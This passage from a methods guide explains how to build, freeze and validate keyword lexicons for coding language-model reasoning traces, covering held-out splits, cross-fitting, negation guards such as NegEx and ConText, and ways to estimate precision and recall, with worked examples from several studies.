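The figures are also weak evidence of how well a prewritten keyword lexicon would do, because language models applied the rules by reading. Parikh also tried two plain string searches. One looked for self-reference, and the rate it found had a rank correlation across models of 0.75 with the coded rate of models citing their own nature or rules. For the other, which looked for expressions of empathy, the correlation was 0.71. These correlations suggest that simple string searches can rank models in roughly the same order as the coding does, but not that they code individual transcripts correctly.

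Parikh tested the manner codes on 50 held-out transcripts. Parikh and two student assistants each coded them without seeing the others' work. Agreement among the three people was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that can handle several coders, compared with 0.66 among the six machines. Parikh then reviewed the human labels against the machine labels and accepted 113 additional marks. After this review, Parikh's labels agreed with the machine majority at 0.83.

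Parikh rightly calls that last figure partly circular, because at least three of the machines had already proposed 112 of the 113 accepted marks. But the review also raised Parikh's agreement with a student who never saw the machines' labels, from 0.33 to 0.83 on naming the user's feelings and from 0.26 to 0.80 on warnings. This suggests that Parikh had missed real instances the first time.

Even the held-out transcripts may have influenced the codebook. Parikh took no examples from them, but the LLM coders had applied the draft to "every transcript" before the revision. If that included the 50 held-out transcripts, the coders' disagreements on them could have affected the final definitions. A stricter design would keep the held-out texts from both the coders and the author until the codebook is final.

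### Splitting before reading

Researchers can still learn from reading the traces if they divide them first. They read one part, the development set, as often as they like and leave the held-out set alone until the lexicon is final. Egami and colleagues recommend an even split as a default, and advise using the held-out half only once and keeping it out of preliminary steps such as cleaning the text. An outside party can hold that half to make the separation more credible.

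It makes sense to split reasoning traces by question rather than by trace. Two traces that answer the same question about a ruin share names, dates and arguments, so an expression tuned on one will fit the other better than it would fit a trace about chemistry. The researcher can also divide the questions so that both parts have a similar mix of subjects and difficulty.

Splitting the traces makes the estimates less precise. In the two-prompt example, using half the traces for discovery leaves 100 per prompt for the test. The standard error for one phrase rises from 3 points to 4.2, and the smallest difference that would count as significant rises from about 6 points to more than 8. This loss matters less in large collections. When Egami and colleagues studied 113,424 complaints to an American consumer protection agency, they put only 10% in the development set, which still gave them more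 than 11,000 complaints. Researchers who can still run the model may not need to split their traces, because they can generate new ones on new questions after finishing the lexicon.

### Freezing and dating the lexicon

A split only works if the lexicon stops changing before the researcher opens the held-out set. Freezing the lexicon means saving the expressions, matching rules and scoring rule in a dated file, preferably somewhere public so others can see the file came before the result. It also helps to fix the planned comparison then. Otherwise the researcher could keep the lexicon unchanged but switch from presence to rate, or drop a model whose results don't fit, after seeing which choice gives the better result.

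Researchers will sometimes find a mistake in a lexicon after freezing it. Egami and colleagues had a similar problem in a survey about how a person's criminal record affects the punishment people recommend for entering the United States illegally. They used software to group 1,000 respondents' written answers by topic and named the topics from the development half. Some of the names proved inaccurate for the held-out half. They had planned for answers about prison, deportation and letting the person stay, but the answers suggested other categories.

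Correcting the topic names at that point would have defeated the purpose of the split, so the team surveyed another 1,000 people about two months later. This time two members named the topics independently and agreed on a final set before opening the held-out half. The main result was similar in both surveys, with respondents favouring harsher treatment of someone with a criminal record.

A researcher who can't collect new data can report the frozen lexicon's result together with its known errors, as in one audit of a bias labeller, where the rules were deliberately not retuned. The researcher can also report a corrected result, but should label it exploratory. The corrected lexicon must be tested on new texts before anyone can quote its accuracy.

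### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting allows every trace to be used in the final test. The researcher splits the traces into two halves, chooses expressions from the first half to score the second, then chooses expressions from the second to score the first. In the two-prompt example, averaging the two results uses all 400 traces, but no trace is scored with expressions chosen from it. The expected difference is again zero, and the standard error is close to that of the full set. The researcher can also split the traces into more than two parts and score each part with expressions chosen from the others.

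This procedure suits automatic selection much better than choosing phrases by reading. Someone who has read the first half cannot forget it before choosing phrases from the second, so human selection needs a different reader for each half. The procedure also produces more than one lexicon, and its result describes the method of building them rather than any single list that another researcher could reuse.

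The lexicons may not even measure the same thing. Egami and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary experiment on four people, two of whom receive a treatment that changes what they talk about. The answers cover either two topics or four, depending on which two people are treated, so a researcher who takes the categories from the answers would measure different outcomes in each case. In the professor experiment, one half might yield phrases about the professor's expertise, and the other might yield phrases about the model's own uncertainty. Defining the code in advance, and letting only the expressions vary between halves, reduces this risk.

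### Holding out whole models or prompts

Random splitting and cross-fitting protect against bias from tuning and selecting expressions on the traces being scored. Neither these methods nor freezing the lexicon protects against matches on words repeated from the prompt, or against a lexicon fitted to one model's phrasing. If the lexicon contains "hint" because the prompt does, it will match repetitions of the prompt's wording in both halves of the data. If all the development traces come from one model, the held-out traces from that model will contain the same recurring phrases.

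To test whether a lexicon works beyond the prompts and models it was developed on, the researcher has to hold out whole prompts or whole models. A lexicon developed on prompts that say "a professor thinks" should still work when the prompt says "a specialist has suggested", and one developed on three models should still find most endorsements in a fourth. The drawback is that few studies include many models, and each one held out removes a source of expressions. If the researcher adds phrases to improve the lexicon's coverage of the fourth model, that model becomes part of the development set, and a clean test requires a fifth.

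The codebook in Parikh's study came from three scenes, where six of the 17 manner codes differed clearly between the companies that made the models. Parikh then wrote six new scenes and registered predictions before testing them. Four of the six differences appeared again, including naming the user's feelings and offering an alternative.

The other two behaviours did not. In one, the model produced a document it should refuse to write, and in the other, it cited its own nature or rules. The share of variation between models associated with the company fell from 0.56 to 0.25 for the first and from 0.52 to 0.24 for the second. When company names are shuffled at random, the share averages about 0.16 and reaches 0.26 to 0.28 in one shuffle out of 20, so neither result can be distinguished from chance.

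Selection may have exaggerated the original differences, but the results from the new scenes do not rule them out. Both behaviours mainly arise in the three new scenes that asked for something the model should refuse. In those scenes, self-citation differed significantly between companies (p = 0.043), and producing the document came close to doing so (p = 0.077). Most of the models were the same in both rounds, so the results show how well the codes carry over to new situations rather than to new models.

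## Deciding what a negation guard should do

A negation guard is a rule that discards or reverses a match when a negating word applies to it. For example, it can stop "I won't go with the professor" from counting as an endorsement. The researcher has to decide which words count as negating, how far from the match to search for them, and whether to discard or reverse the match. To avoid circularity, they make these decisions before freezing the lexicon.

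Some codes don't need a negation guard. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models medical questions with a hint about the answer and measured how often the explanations explicitly referred to the hint. "I am ignoring the hint" counts as an explicit reference, so a guard that discarded it would make the rate too low. The same sentence must not count in the professor experiment, because that experiment codes endorsement.

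### Finding what a negating word applies to

The simplest guard searches a fixed number of words before the match for a negating word. *A Simple Algorithm for Identifying Negated Findings and Diseases in Discharge Summaries* (Chapman, Bridewell and colleagues, 2001) describes an early example, NegEx. In discharge summaries, the reports hospitals write when patients leave, doctors often record what a patient does not have, so a search for "infection" also finds "no infection".

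NegEx processes one sentence at a time, after other software has removed the punctuation and marked the names of diseases and symptoms. It skips phrases that look like negations but aren't, such as "gram negative", which describes a type of bacterium. When it reaches a real negation phrase, such as "no", "denied" or "without", it marks a disease or symptom named later in the sentence as absent if no more than five words separate it from the phrase. A few phrases, such as "unlikely", instead negate a disease or symptom named before them.

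Three doctors labelled the 1,235 diseases and symptoms in 1,000 test sentences. Chapman and colleagues then compared NegEx with an older rule that negated everything from any of six negation phrases to the end of the sentence. 84.5% of the terms NegEx marked as absent really were absent, compared with 68.4% for the older rule. But in the 500 sentences that contained one of NegEx's phrases, the older rule found 88.3% of the absent terms, while NegEx found 82.4%. Over all 1,000 sentences, NegEx's figure falls to 77.8%, because another 19 absent terms were in sentences with none of its phrases. Chapman and colleagues also give 88.3% as the older rule's overall figure, but their published counts imply about 83%.

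NegEx may do worse on reasoning traces than on medical text. Three phrases, "no", "without" and "no evidence of", produced 82% of its correct detections, and all three usually come before a noun. Chapman and colleagues expected this, because doctors mostly negate findings and diseases rather than actions. An endorsement is something the model does, so a trace is more likely to negate it with "not" or "won't". "Not" was one of NegEx's least reliable phrases, correct in 14 of 24 cases. It can mislead NegEx in sentences such as "This is not the source of the infection", where the patient does have an infection.

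Any fixed window length is a compromise. A two-word window lets "never absolutely totally confident" count as confidence, while a ten-word window discards the endorsement in "I have not checked the dates, but on balance I'll go with the professor".

A guard can avoid the second mistake by ending its search at "but" or at the edge of a clause. *ConText* (Chapman, Chu and Dowling, 2007) extends NegEx in this way, negating everything up to the end of the sentence or the first of eight terms such as "but", "however" or "though". In 90 emergency department reports, it found 97% of the 773 negated conditions, and 97% of the conditions it marked as negated were correct.

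That is much better than NegEx's published result, but the new boundary may not be the reason. The reports were a different kind, the software looked for only 55 conditions, and an earlier program had already handled words such as "afebrile", meaning without fever. Chapman, Chu and Dowling list these explanations and suggest comparing the two scopes directly.

In reasoning traces, a guard that stops searching for negation at "but" correctly keeps the endorsement in "I'm not certain, but I'll go with the professor". It also keeps the one in "I have no choice but to go with the professor", although "but" doesn't begin a new clause there. Commas are less reliable boundaries. A guard that stops at them misses the rejection in "I will not, despite his title, go with the professor", while one that searches past them discards the endorsement in "I'm not certain, so I'll go with the professor".

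Sometimes the rejection comes after the matched phrase. NegEx missed "nephrotic syndrome was ruled out" for this reason. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, give the example of a reply that begins "I can understand why you like the poem" and continues with "However" and a criticism. A lexicon that counts "I can understand why" as agreement would need to search forwards to detect the disagreement.

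For the professor experiment, a forward search could look for phrases such as "wait, no" and "on second thought". These matches are hard to interpret because they don't always withdraw the endorsement. "I'll go with the professor. Wait, no other answer fits the dates either" contains "wait, no", but the second sentence supports the endorsement. The further ahead the guard searches, the more likely it is to find a correction of something else, such as a date.

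A negation guard can use a grammatical parser instead of word distance. A parser is software that works out how the words in a sentence depend on one another, and the guard discards a match only if the negating word modifies the matched verb. In "I'm not certain, so I'll go with the professor", "not" modifies "certain", so the guard keeps the match. In "I will not, despite his title, go with the professor", "not" modifies "go", so the guard discards the match, no matter how many words separate the two.

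The guard needs a list of verbs that pass a negation on to the next verb, because grammar alone doesn't settle every case. In "I don't think I should go with the professor", the negation belongs to "think", but the speaker still rejects the professor. In "I don't regret going with the professor", it belongs to "regret", and the speaker endorses him. Chapman and colleagues found the same problem in "We did not treat the infection" and "We did not detect an infection". The structures are similar, but the first sentence implies that the patient has an infection and the second implies that the patient doesn't.

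Parsers also make mistakes, probably more often on the fragments and formulas in reasoning traces than on edited prose. *NEGATE* (2026) describes a system that uses word patterns to handle negation in prompts for generated video. The patterns stop at punctuation and certain joining words. The paper gives two reasons for avoiding a parser. Simple patterns can find the explicit negating words in the test prompts, such as "no" and "without", and a parser's variability would make the results harder to interpret. The second reason also applies to reasoning traces, but the first applies only partly, because models can reject a hint without using an obvious negating word.

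### Eleven sentences and two guards

The following invented sentences show how two of these designs behave. The lexicon has one expression, "go with the professor", and ignores case. The window guard discards a match if any of the five words before it is "no", "not", "never", "cannot" or a contraction ending in "n't". The clause guard looks for the same words but searches back only as far as the nearest punctuation mark or "but". It doesn't count "not only", "no doubt" or "can't deny" as negations, and it also discards a match if "wait, no" follows within five words.

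| Sentence | Endorses? | Window guard | Clause guard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I won't go with the professor." | no | discards | discards |
| "I'm not certain, but I'll go with the professor." | yes | discards (wrong) | keeps |
| "I not only go with the professor, I'd bet on B." | yes | discards (wrong) | keeps |
| "There's no doubt I should go with the professor." | yes | discards (wrong) | keeps |
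| "I can't deny I should go with the professor." | yes | discards (wrong) | keeps |
| "I see no reason not to go with the professor." | yes | discards (wrong) | discards (wrong) |
| "It would be wrong to go with the professor." | no | keeps (wrong) | keeps (wrong) |
| "Should I go with the professor?" | no | keeps (wrong) | keeps (wrong) |
| "If the dates were unclear, I'd go with the professor." | no | keeps (wrong) | keeps (wrong) |
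| "A lazy student would write, 'I'll go with the professor.'" | no | keeps (wrong) | keeps (wrong) |
| "I'll go with the professor. Wait, no, the dates rule out B." | no | keeps (wrong) | discards |

Without a guard, the lexicon would keep every match and be right about five sentences. The window guard is right about one and the clause guard about six. These scores don't predict accuracy on real traces, because most of the sentences are deliberately difficult and plain rejections like the first are probably more common in practice. The comparison also favors the clause guard, because its three exceptions come from the sentences in the table. It would still discard "I'd not just go with the professor, I'd bet on B", because "not just" isn't one of those exceptions.

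Exceptions matter even more in lexicons for confidence. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) includes "no doubt", "without a doubt" and "undeniably" among its 65 expressions of certainty. A guard for this kind of list has to search only outside the matched expression, or it will find the "no" in "no doubt" and discard the match. If a list for hesitation also contains "doubt", the longest-match rule has to cover both lists.

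Some researchers try to prevent false matches by listing phrases to exclude. The hint detector in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) counts phrases such as "the hint" and "the clue" as acknowledgment, and has a hand-made exclusion list. Such a list is predictable, but it can only exclude phrases that someone thought to list.

Both guards fail on the double negation in "no reason not to". Keeping the match when the number of negating words is even would fix this sentence but miscode others. "No, I won't go with the professor" has two negating words within five words of the match and is still a rejection.

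Both guards miss "It would be wrong to" because it contains none of their negating words. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes negating words such as "not", negating parts of words such as "un-" and "-less", and verbs with a negative meaning such as "refuse", "reject" and "avoid". A guard that lists only "no" and "not" therefore misses "it would be unwise to go with the professor" and "I refuse to go with the professor". Adding "wrong" to the list would catch the sentence in the table, but would also make the window guard discard "I may be wrong, but I'll go with the professor".

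The question, the conditional and the quotation contain no negation, so they need separate rules. ConText also marks medical conditions as hypothetical when they follow a trigger such as "if", as in advice to return if a fever develops. In the emergency department reports, it found 33 of 40 hypothetical conditions and wrongly marked two others. A similar rule would remove the conditional in the table, but it would also remove some endorsements, such as "If I have to choose, I'll go with the professor".

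A guard that discards matches in questions would correctly remove "Should I go with the professor?" But if the trace continues "Yes, he knows the site", the guard has removed the only match in a real endorsement. Quotation marks can help identify text repeated from the prompt, but traces don't always put repeated text in quotation marks.

### Discarding a match or reversing it

When the guard finds a negation, it can either discard the match, leaving it out of the count, or reverse it by assigning the opposite code. In the professor experiment, the opposite code would be "rejects the hint".

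*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) takes the first approach in a study of how people and models express confidence. Its software counts phrases such as "I am certain that" and subtracts the negated versions, so "I am not certain that" adds nothing to the count for the original phrase. The subtraction doesn't add it to the count for doubt either.

Discarding a negated match is usually safer than reversing it, because a trace can lack an endorsement without containing a rejection. For example, "I haven't decided whether to go with the professor" neither endorses nor rejects the professor's view. Discarding the match correctly codes the sentence as having no endorsement, but reversing it would wrongly code a rejection.

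The guard's mistakes also affect the reported rates. Suppose a lexicon matches 300 of 1,000 traces without a guard, and adding one gives the following results.

| | Endorse | Reject | Only mention | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lexicon matches | 210 | 60 | 30 | 300 |
| Guard removes | 20 | 50 | 0 | 70 |
| Guard keeps | 190 | 10 | 30 | 230 |

Without the guard, the reported endorsement rate is 30% and precision is 70% (210 of 300). With it, the rate falls to 23% and precision rises to 83% (190 of 230). The guard also removes 20 true endorsements, nearly a tenth of those the lexicon had matched. It doesn't remove the 30 traces that only mention the professor, because they contain no negation near the match.

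Whether 23% is a better estimate than 30% depends on how many of the 700 traces that the lexicon never matched endorse the professor. If none do, the true rate is 21%, and the guard has reduced the error from 9 percentage points to 2. If 60 do, in words such as "I'll take his word for it", the true rate is 27%. The estimate was then 3 points too high without the guard and is 4 points too low with it, because false matches had been offsetting the missed endorsements. Precision improves by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher who looks only at flagged traces can't tell whether the guard has made the rate more accurate.

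Reversing the 70 matches instead of discarding them would leave the endorsement rate at 23% and add a rejection rate of 7%. Only 50 of those 70 traces are real rejections, so the new code's precision is 71%. The other 20 are endorsements, and the guard misses 10 real rejections. These errors partly cancel out, so the 7% rate is close to the true share of traces that match the lexicon and reject the professor, which is 6%.

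Reversal also increases the error from each lost endorsement if the researcher combines the codes into one score. If an endorsement adds 1 and a rejection subtracts 1, discarding the 20 endorsements lowers the total by 20, but reversing them lowers it by 40. A researcher who wants to measure rejection would do better to give it its own definition and expressions, such as "I disagree with the professor" and "the professor must be mistaken", because a reversing guard would miss the many rejections that don't contain a negated endorsement.

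### Guarding one match or the whole trace

A guard can accept or reject each match separately, or the whole trace at once. Consider a trace that contains "I won't go with the professor yet" and, after a page of analysis, "The dates don't help, so I'll go with the professor". A guard that checks each match separately, and looks for negation only within the match's own clause, discards the first match and keeps the second, so the trace counts as an endorsement. A guard that discards the whole trace after finding one negated match misses that endorsement.

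NegEx had this fault on a smaller scale. If a sentence mentioned a disease twice and negated one mention, NegEx treated both as negated. One test sentence described a patient as neutropenic (short of a type of white blood cell) and then as no longer neutropenic two days later. Chapman and colleagues recommend judging each mention separately.

The crudest guard discards a match if a negating word appears anywhere in the text. *Linguistic Blind Spots in Clinical Decision Extraction* (2026) searches passages of clinical text for terms such as "denies" and "no evidence", though it uses them to describe the passages rather than to discard matches. The paper calls the resulting measures coarse because they ignore which words a negation applies to. Such a guard is almost useless on long traces. If one sentence in 20 contains a negating word and the sentences are independent, 87% of 40-sentence traces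 will contain at least one. The guard would remove most endorsements along with the rejections, and it would remove more of them from models that write longer traces.

A guard that judges each match separately still needs a rule for combining the results. If one surviving match is enough to code a trace as an endorsement, a model that first writes "I'll go with the professor" and ends with "No, I won't go with the professor" is coded as endorsing him. Using only the last match gives the right code here, and it suits a definition that excludes reasons withdrawn before the answer. But it fails when the model withdraws the endorsement in words the lexicon doesn't match, such as "The dates rule out B after all".

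### Codes in which the negation is the signal

When the code is refusal, discarding every negated match would remove much of what the researcher wants to count, because "I can't" and "I won't" are among the most obvious signs that a model is refusing. The guard should accept negations that are part of a listed expression and look for phrases that change the expression's meaning. For example, the refusal list in *Defensive Refusal Bias* contains "I can't help", which also matches "I can't help but admire this recipe". It matches "It's not that I can't help" too, where another negation cancels the refusal.

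Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, had to handle both uses of negation. Alam audited a method for tracing social bias to attention heads, small components of a language model. Alam asked two models to choose between social groups, for example by asking whether men or women are more trustworthy. A rule-based labeller coded each response as unfair if it chose a group, fair if it declined or hedged, and unclassifiable otherwise.

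An earlier version of the labeller looked for listed refusal words and group names. It coded a response as unfair if the response opened with a group's name or named exactly one group without hedging. Alam searched all 3,932 stored responses for three kinds of mistakes and added a rule for each.

| Response | Earlier label | Correct label | Instances found | New rule correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
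| "Leadership quality isn't defined by race" | unclassifiable | fair | 26 | 21 of 26 (81%) |
| "I believe X are lazier than Y" | unclassifiable | unfair | 18 | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| "Rich people are not inherently more intelligent than poor people" | unfair | fair | 15 | 5 of 7 (71%) |

The earlier labeller had no refusal phrase that matched the first response, where "isn't" is the only sign that the model is declining to choose. It couldn't handle the second because that response names both groups. The new rule for comparisons has to check for negation, since "X are not lazier than Y" is a refusal to choose. Alam's first draft lacked that check and would have coded such answers as unfair, so Alam rejected it. Only the third rule is a guard in the usual sense, because it cancels a match on the opening group name.

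The figures in the last column come from 56 flagged responses that Alam labelled by hand without seeing the labeller's output. Across all 175 hand-labelled responses, the new rules corrected 36 labels and made 4 correct ones wrong. The rules clearly improve labelling for the kinds of response they target, but the precision of each rule is uncertain. A precision of 5 out of 7, for example, has a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 92%.

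Alam chose not to adjust the rules to fix the remaining errors, because that would have fitted the rules to the hand-labelled responses. The audit had found the same fault in an earlier check, where Alam adjusted a labeller to 100 responses and then measured 100% agreement on those responses.

For the main test, Alam labelled 120 responses from the evaluation data, again without seeing the labeller's output. The new labeller agreed with 86.7% of these labels (95% interval 79.4% to 91.6%) and the earlier one with 84.2% (76.6% to 89.6%). The difference is three responses, too few to show that the new labeller is better. A paired test suits these data better than comparing the intervals, because both labellers coded the same responses, and it gives a p-value of at least 0.25.

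The rules were unlikely to produce a large gain because the three patterns are rare. Alam found 59 instances in the 3,932 responses, or 1.5%. A typical sample of 120 would contain about two. The rules could still affect a comparison if the patterns were concentrated in one condition. When Alam rescored the experiments, the increase in unfair answers after switching off the selected heads shrank from 2.5 to 1.3 percentage points in one model and from 10.6 to 8.6 in the other. Neither increase was statistically significant under either labeller.

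Alam also tried a forward search to catch responses that begin with a disclaimer and then choose a group anyway. This version coded a response as unfair if a refusal phrase was followed by a word signalling a change of direction and then a group name. It agreed with 96.2% of the labels on the responses used to develop it but only 90.0% on 30 held-out responses, which was no better than the version without the search. It also wrongly coded one more response as fair than that version did. Alam kept it only as a check on the main results.

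The labeller's largest weakness may have been its length limit rather than its handling of negation. It reads only the first 250 characters of each response. It agreed with the human labels on 90.7% of responses within that limit and 69.6% of longer ones, although the same person wrote the rules and supplied all the labels.

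## Checking every expression and the lexicon as a whole

A full check of a lexicon needs more than one reader, whereas Alam's 120 blind labels came from only one. The check should also include texts that the lexicon didn't flag. In *Text as Data*, a guide for political scientists, Grimmer and Stewart (2013) write that automated methods make large collections of text much cheaper to analyse but don't replace careful thought. They conclude that methodologists must contribute new methods of validation as well as new methods of analysis. For a keyword lexicon, most of the difficulty is in choosing which texts people read.

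### Drawing and reading the sample

It makes sense to check a lexicon twice, first on the development set, where the researcher can still repair or remove expressions, and then on the held-out set, where the researcher only measures its accuracy.

Both checks should sample flagged texts separately for each expression. If a lexicon has 40 expressions, a random sample of 100 flagged texts may contain almost only matches of the three or four most common. The researcher can instead take 20 matches of each expression, or all of them if there are fewer. This overrepresents rare expressions, so the researcher has to weight each expression by its total number of matches when calculating overall precision.

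The sample also needs unflagged texts, because they contain any endorsements the lexicon missed. The researcher shuffles these with the flagged texts and removes anything that shows which is which, such as highlighted phrases. If the study compares models, hiding their names also helps.

Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026), in *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, illustrate the risk of showing reviewers the automatic labels. They gave language models arithmetic problems and a calculator that returned a wrong result 15% of the time, then audited the software that labelled the models' behavior. In their first review, one author read 90 traces with the labels in view and confirmed every label on 67 of them in a single step. They acknowledge that this favors agreement. The label for whether the final answer was correct matched the reviewer's judgment every time, but all of those matches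 came from the 67 traces confirmed in a single step.

Two readers then code every sampled trace separately, using the written definition. They should code the whole trace before learning which phrase matched, because a lexicon can reach the right code through the wrong phrase. Suppose a trace contains the question "Should I go with the professor?" and, two paragraphs later, a decision to "take his word for it". The lexicon matches the question, which isn't an endorsement, but the later decision makes the trace one. After coding the trace, the readers can judge the matched passage separately. In this example, the trace counts as correct when they calculate the lexicon's precision, but the match counts as an error for that expression.

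The researcher measures agreement before the readers discuss their codes, since discussion will raise it. The readers can then settle disputes by returning to the definition, or a third person can decide. If a dispute leads to a new rule, the readers have to apply it to the traces they have already coded. With the original codes kept, the researcher can calculate the lexicon's precision and recall against each reader's judgments as well as the agreed ones. If the results differ widely, the lexicon's measured accuracy depends on who read the traces.

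### Estimating recall from unflagged traces

Suppose the frozen lexicon flags 200 of 1,000 held-out traces from the professor experiment. The readers code 100 flagged traces and 100 unflagged ones, with these results.

| | Traces | Read | Endorsements found | Estimated endorsements |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 80 | 160 |
| Unflagged | 800 | 100 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 85 | 200 |

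Precision is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 87%. Estimated recall is also 80%, because the lexicon flags about 160 of an estimated 200 endorsements.

The readers could not have estimated recall from the flagged traces alone. Recall would be 100% if the 800 unflagged traces contained no endorsements and 50% if they contained 160. In either case, the readers would find 80 endorsements in 100 flagged traces.

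The recall estimate is much less certain than the precision estimate because it depends on five traces. Finding 5 endorsements in 100 traces is compatible with a true share of about 2.2% to 11.2% (a 95% Wilson interval, which suits small percentages), or 17 to 89 missed endorsements in 800 traces. Recall could therefore be anywhere from 64% (160/249) to 90% (160/177). The uncertainty in the 160 widens this range slightly.

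Recall has to be calculated with weights because the readers saw half of the flagged traces but only an eighth of the unflagged ones. Each endorsement they found among the flagged traces represents two in the full set, and each one they found among the unflagged traces represents eight. Dividing the 80 endorsements found among flagged traces by the 85 found in total ignores this difference and gives a recall of 94%, which is too high.

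Adeniji and colleagues made this correction when they checked a label called quiet replacement. It applies when a model drops the calculator's wrong result and uses the right one without rerunning the calculation or remarking on the error. The software searches the model's next two thoughts for 19 phrases that would count as a remark, so the labelling rule contains a small lexicon. The team drew 30 events from the 1,020 the software had flagged and 30 from 2,148 it had not, and hid the flags from two readers.

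One reader reached a verdict on 47 of these 60 events, confirming 20 of 23 flagged ones and finding 10 quiet replacements among 24 unflagged ones. Estimated recall is 50% when each group is weighted by its size, compared with 67% from the raw counts (20 of 30). In eight of the ten apparent misses, the model had rerun the identical calculation, which the definition excludes. If those eight don't count as misses, estimated recall rises to 83%. Most of the software's apparent weakness therefore came from the reader applying a broader definition than the rule's.

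Reading more unflagged traces narrows the interval slowly. If the readers of the professor traces coded 400 unflagged traces and found 20 endorsements, the range for recall would shrink from 64–90% to about 72–86%. It would be somewhat narrower still because they would have read half of the group.

Readers can save work by concentrating on traces where misses are likely. Suppose 250 of the 800 unflagged traces mention the professor, and all 40 missed endorsements are among them. Reading 100 of these would turn up about 16 endorsements and give the same range of 72–86%. But readers can't assume that the other 550 traces contain no endorsements, since a model might write "I'll trust the expert here". If they read 50 of those and found no endorsements, the true share could still be almost 6%, which would mean 32 more misses.

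### Expressions with few matches

A lexicon's overall precision can hide expressions that are usually wrong. Suppose the lexicon in the example has twelve expressions, each flagged trace matches only one of them, and the 100 flagged traces in the sample break down as follows.

| Expression | Flagged traces | Read | Right | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "go with the professor" | 130 | 65 | 60 | 92% |
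| "trust the professor" | 40 | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Ten others, three matches each | 30 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| All | 200 | 100 | 80 | 80% |

Two expressions produce 85% of the matches, so they largely determine the overall figure. The other ten are right only one time in five.

These ten could still decide the result of a comparison. Suppose 500 of the traces come from each of two models, and the two common expressions flag 85 traces from each. If the other 30 matches all come from the second model, the reported endorsement rates are 17% and 23%. The whole gap of 6 percentage points then comes from expressions that would look unreliable if each were checked separately. At a precision of 20%, those 30 matches contain about 6 endorsements, which would justify a gap of only 1.2 points.

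An expression with no errors in a small sample may still have a high error rate. If an expression is wrong in a share *e* of its matches, the chance that *n* matches are all right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With ten matches, this chance falls to 5% when *e* is about 26%, so ten correct matches out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of up to about 26%. Bringing that limit down to 5% takes about 60 matches with no errors. When there are more than about 30 matches and all are correct, the limit is close to 3 divided by the number of matches.

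A rare expression seldom matches 60 times in one study, but the researcher can look for more matches in a larger collection of traces from the same models and similar prompts. This adds little work, because the readers only have to look at the traces that match. If there still aren't enough matches, the expression remains unvalidated, and the researcher can drop it, pool it with others or report its matches separately.

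Suppose the readers in the example then read all 30 of the rare matches and find 6 endorsements. Dropping the ten rare expressions would leave 170 flagged traces, of which about 154 are right. Precision would rise from 80% to about 91%, and recall would fall from 80% to 77%. The gain in precision looks worth the loss in recall, but the researcher can't report 91% as the shorter lexicon's precision, because they chose what to drop by reading the same traces. A rule set in advance, such as dropping every expression with fewer than ten matches, avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on whether the matches were right.

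Pooling treats the ten expressions as one. Six correct matches out of 30 give a precision of 20%, with an interval of roughly 10% to 37% for similar texts, which is enough to reject the group. However, all three of one expression's matches might have been correct while another's were all wrong. Pooling is more reasonable for expressions that vary only in form, such as "defer to the professor" and "deferring to the professor", than for expressions that share only their rarity.

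Separate reporting keeps the rare expressions but shows how much the results depend on them. In this example, the researcher would report that the two common expressions flag 17% of traces and the unvalidated ones flag another 3%. Readers would also see that the gap between the two models disappears without the unvalidated expressions. Separate reporting is best when a rare expression seems important to the code or when the researcher has to use a published lexicon unchanged. Otherwise, dropping the unvalidated expressions is simpler, provided the researcher reports the loss of recall.

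An expression that never matches has no precision to measure. If it matches none of 1,000 traces, its wording probably occurs in fewer than 0.3% of similar traces. But the pattern might be broken, for example by the wrong kind of apostrophe. Running it on an invented sentence that it should match will show whether it works. A working expression that never matches doesn't affect the current result, but it may match, rightly or wrongly, when someone uses the lexicon on another model.

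### A dictionary with precision for every keyword

In *AI Is Turning Too Human*, Zhu (2026) checked a keyword dictionary expression by expression. Zhu used the dictionary to find posts about AI on the Reddit forum r/teenagers and compared its matches with human codes for 297 posts from June 2025. The humans coded each post's topic, which is easier to recognise from keywords than endorsement is. The table below combines Zhu's less common keywords.

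| Keyword | Matches | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "AI" | 78 | 69 |
| "ChatGPT" | 48 | 48 |
| Eight keywords with two to six matches each | 24 | 22 |
| Thirteen keywords with one match each | 13 | 11 |

The dictionary's overall precision was 91.5%, but "AI" and "ChatGPT" account for 77% of the matches (some posts matched more than one keyword). Given 48 correct matches, the error rate for "ChatGPT" is probably below about 6%. Zhu lists a precision of 100% for "AI slop" and 0% for "AI detector", but each figure is based on a single post, so neither is a reliable guide to how the keyword would perform on other posts. Zhu also names "Copilot" among the terms added to the dictionary, but the table of keywords has no row for it, so readers can't tell whether it ever matched.

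The dictionary's reported recall of 85.5% was measured on the same 297 posts used to refine it. Zhu's initial dictionary found only 33 of the 152 posts that human coding had identified as being about AI. Zhu then analysed its errors and added terms to catch recurring misses. Much of the improvement would probably carry over to new posts, because teenagers who write about AI often use the word "AI". There is less reason to trust an entry such as the misspelling "GTP", which matched one post and may have been added because of it.

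Another problem is that a language model had already classified all 297 posts as being about AI, so any relevant post it missed couldn't count against the dictionary's recall. This selection may also have raised the measured precision. For example, a case-insensitive search for "AI" could match "j'ai" in a French post, but the language model would probably have screened out that post, so the error wouldn't appear among the 297. A random sample from the whole forum, including posts that neither method had flagged, would address both problems. It would contain few relevant posts, though, given that the final dictionary matched only 0.43% of submissions from 2023 to 2025.

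### Agreement when the code is rare

Reference labels are useful only if different readers assign them in much the same way. Adeniji and colleagues found that this did not hold for verification, meaning whether the model re-checked a calculator result. Their detector searches for a repeated calculation and separately records phrases such as "double-check" as claims to have checked. Its labels matched those of the author who reviewed the traces in 67 of 81 cases (83%), but kappa was only 0.29.

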